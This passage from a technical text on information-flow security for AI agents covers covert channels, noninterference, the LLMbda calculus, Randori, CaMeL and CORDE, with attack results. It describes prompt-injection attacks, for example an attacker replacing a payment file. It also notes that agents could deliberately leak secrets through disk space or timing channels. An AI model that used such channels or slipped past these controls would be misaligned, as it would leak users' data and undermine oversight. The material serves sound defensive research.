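Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied how someone could run another person's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to write to its owner's files is not enough, because Lampson listed several other routes, including the bill for the program's work and the program's effect on the speed of the system. Even permission to read can create a route, because if the operating system blocks writes to a file while another program is reading it, a failed write reveals that somebody has the file open.

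Lampson sorted the routes into three groups. *Storage channels* use something that one program can change and another can read. *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill, exist to carry other information. *Covert channels*, such as the load on the system, aren't meant to carry information at all. Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly. Loepere, for example, also applies it to a full disk.

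Lampson also noted that a program that gives wrong answers leaves its user with evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Similarly, an overseer can tell from the final files that a postcondition is false, but generally can't tell from them that an agent learned something it shouldn't have.

The standard definition of secrecy therefore compares two runs of the system that differ only in the secret. The system has *noninterference* if an observer who isn't allowed to see the secret observes the same thing both times. If the system involves chance, the observer must see each result with the same probability whichever secret is used. A Hoare triple can't express this because it describes one run at a time.

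Suppose `pricing/` contains a secret list of product groups that will go on sale, and agent P's tests write 1 GB of logs for each group. Agent S can't read the list, but both agents use the same 30 GB disk.

| | First run | Second run |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Groups on the secret list | 4 | 9 |
| Agent P's logs | 4 GB | 9 GB |
| Free space that agent S can see | 26 GB | 21 GB |
| Does agent P change anything of agent S's? | No | No |

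The frame rule holds in both runs, and agent S's files and postcondition are unaffected. But the free space reveals how many groups will go on sale. Timing could reveal it too if agent P's tests kept a shared processor busy for a minute per group and slowed agent S's tests. Agents could also use channels like these deliberately.

The locality condition permits such leaks because extra state may rule out some of a command's possible results, as with memory allocation. A write that may succeed or return "disk full" is therefore local, even though the result depends on what other agents have stored.

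### Closing channels and limiting them

A disk quota closes the channel in this example if agent S can see only its own quota. The equivalent for time is a fixed slice of the processor. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory, and describes a version of seL4 designed to do so. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) says that in seL4's information-flow proofs, each group of programs gets fixed time slices in a fixed order. A group that finishes early can't give the rest of its slice to another group without revealing that it has finished, so some processor time goes unused. Fixed slices don't close every timing channel, and the proofs don't address timing. The 2023 work aims to extend them to cover it.

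Limiting a channel is often easier than closing it. Loepere suggests making the system's answers less precise, which here could mean rounding the free space to the nearest 10 GB. Another option is to log attempts to use the channel. This works for a full disk, because programs rarely keep asking for space after a refusal, but channels that depend on ordinary memory use would fill the log with normal events. Under the security standard that Multics had to meet, engineers had to close or slow down any channel that could carry more than 100 bits a second, but for channels that carried fewer than 10, they only had to include a warning in the administrator's manual.

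Removing an agent's network access closes many channels at once. The agent can't upload a file that triggers a build, follow a web page's instruction to send data elsewhere, or use up the carrier's rate limit. But without network access, agent S also can't look up the carrier's current rates or install a missing library. Agents on the same machine still share its disk and processor, and files written offline can still trigger a build when the orchestrator merges them. Lampson considered an even stricter rule, under which a program may not call any other program, and called it "quite impractical".

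Shiina and colleagues allow communication but require a record of it. Their system, CORDE, must log the exact contents, the recipient and a reason before it sends a user's data out. The user can later read this log, and any attempt to alter it is detectable. CORDE gives the user the evidence that Lampson found missing, though it would not have stopped the leak to the café's website. On 723 test tasks with frequent calls to outside services, logging added 0.44% to the average time per task.

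### The LLMbda calculus

A system can track where information goes instead of cutting channels. *Information-flow control* attaches labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and gives the same labels to anything computed from it. The system checks the labels before each sensitive action. In the shop, a summary of the sale list would carry the label "secret", so the check would keep it out of a public log.

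This tracking is easy to get wrong. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a mistake in CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection. When a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL adds the secret's label to the variable only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret.

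Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to rule out such mistakes. A program can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label. If a secret determines whether code runs, that code may not add to a public conversation. Without this rule, the absence of a message could reveal the secret, as the unchanged variable does in CaMeL.

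The main theorem is a form of noninterference. The definition has to allow for two complications, since models give random answers and a program may stop without a result. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each visible result for two different secrets. They are *compatible* if some ω exists with

μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω, and a total for ω of at most 1

where ≤ applies to every result separately. Suppose an agent tells a customer whether an order ships free:

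| Visible result | With secret A | With secret B | Larger of the two |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| "Ships free" | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| "Pays for delivery" | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| No result | 20% | 20% | Not counted |

The larger values add up to 90%, so these probabilities are compatible. The two columns could have matched if more of the unfinished runs had finished. If secret B instead gave 10% and 90%, the larger values would be 50% and 90%, which add up to 140%, so the theorem rules out this case. When a program always finishes, the probabilities for both secrets must be equal.

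The definition therefore permits a small leak, since an observer may learn something from whether a run stops. CaMeL retries failed attempts in a loop outside its tracked program, and Garby and colleagues point out that these retries could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. Their agent, Randori, keeps the loop inside the tracked program. It tests its code on artificial data until the code works, and only then uses the real data.

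### What the proof covers and assumes

Garby and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean. The main theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. A second theorem shows that *endorsement*, in which a program relabels untrusted data as trusted, can't cause secrets to leak. A third shows that the interpreter, the program that runs the agent and calls the model, produces results with the probabilities given by the language's mathematical definition.

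These results rest on several assumptions:

- All data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real agents use outside tools and data.
- A developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check before every sensitive action.
- The model's answer depends only on the conversation and on chance. A model server that let one user's requests affect another's answers would violate this.

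The definition also compares only results and conversations, so an observer who has a clock or can see how full the disk is may still learn something.

Information-flow control can prevent agents from doing legitimate work. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 without its checks and 18 with them. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, Randori's task was to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

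Endorsement probably explains part of Randori's higher score. Without it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. But endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible, because the agent had marked the file's contents as trusted.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar drawback when they added information-flow checks to ELBA. In a test on workplace-chat tasks, they forced subagents to obey any injected instruction the subagents read. Without the checks, up to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell from 494–558 to 294–351 out of 735.

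### Checking an agent runtime before it runs

Labels inside an agent's program are not enough if the software around it can write data elsewhere. CORDE (Shiina et al., November 2026) checks part of that software in advance. Its agent runtime, the program that passes messages between the model and the tools, is written in Rust.

The runtime wraps each user's data in a type that records whose data it is. Code can unwrap the data only inside a marked block, and a block may handle only one user's data. Anything that comes out of the block gets wrapped again. To send data out, the code needs a value of a different type, which CORDE creates only after the log entry is complete. Rust's ownership rules then let the program send that value at most once.

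The blocks could still leak data if a function called inside one of them wrote to a file or a global variable. A static checker looks for such *effects*, meaning changes to anything outside the block. It follows every call it can into the libraries and rejects the program if it finds an unauthorised write or an operation it can't analyse. This resembles a footprint check, but it examines the program's code instead of a finished run.

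Shiina and colleagues used an existing agent framework, Rig, without changing it. The runtime's six marked blocks contain 184 lines of code in total, but the analysis also followed their calls, which brought the total to 41,622 statements in the compiler's simplified version of the code. About three quarters of those statements came from Rust's standard library. All six blocks passed, and the analysis took less than eight minutes, so an orchestrator could run such a check each time somebody changes the runtime.

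The checker treats the model server, the connections to tools and the software that stores conversations as trusted, and doesn't examine them. It also ignores information revealed by whether the program crashes, and CORDE as a whole excludes timing channels.

For a team of agents, the most important exclusion is that the checker doesn't analyse scheduling or interference between requests that the runtime handles at the same time. If thirty subagents send requests to one runtime, the check can show that the marked code for each request makes no unauthorised writes, but not that the requests don't affect each other.

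Shiina and colleagues deal with two such effects through settings on the model server. The server keeps some of its earlier computations to answer similar prompts faster, and this could reveal what another user had asked. CORDE therefore gives each user a separate part of this cache. The server also processes several requests together, which can slightly change the numerical results of each one, so CORDE turns on a mode that prevents this. The static checker provides neither protection, so an overseer would have to confirm separately that both settings are on and that the server applies them correctly.
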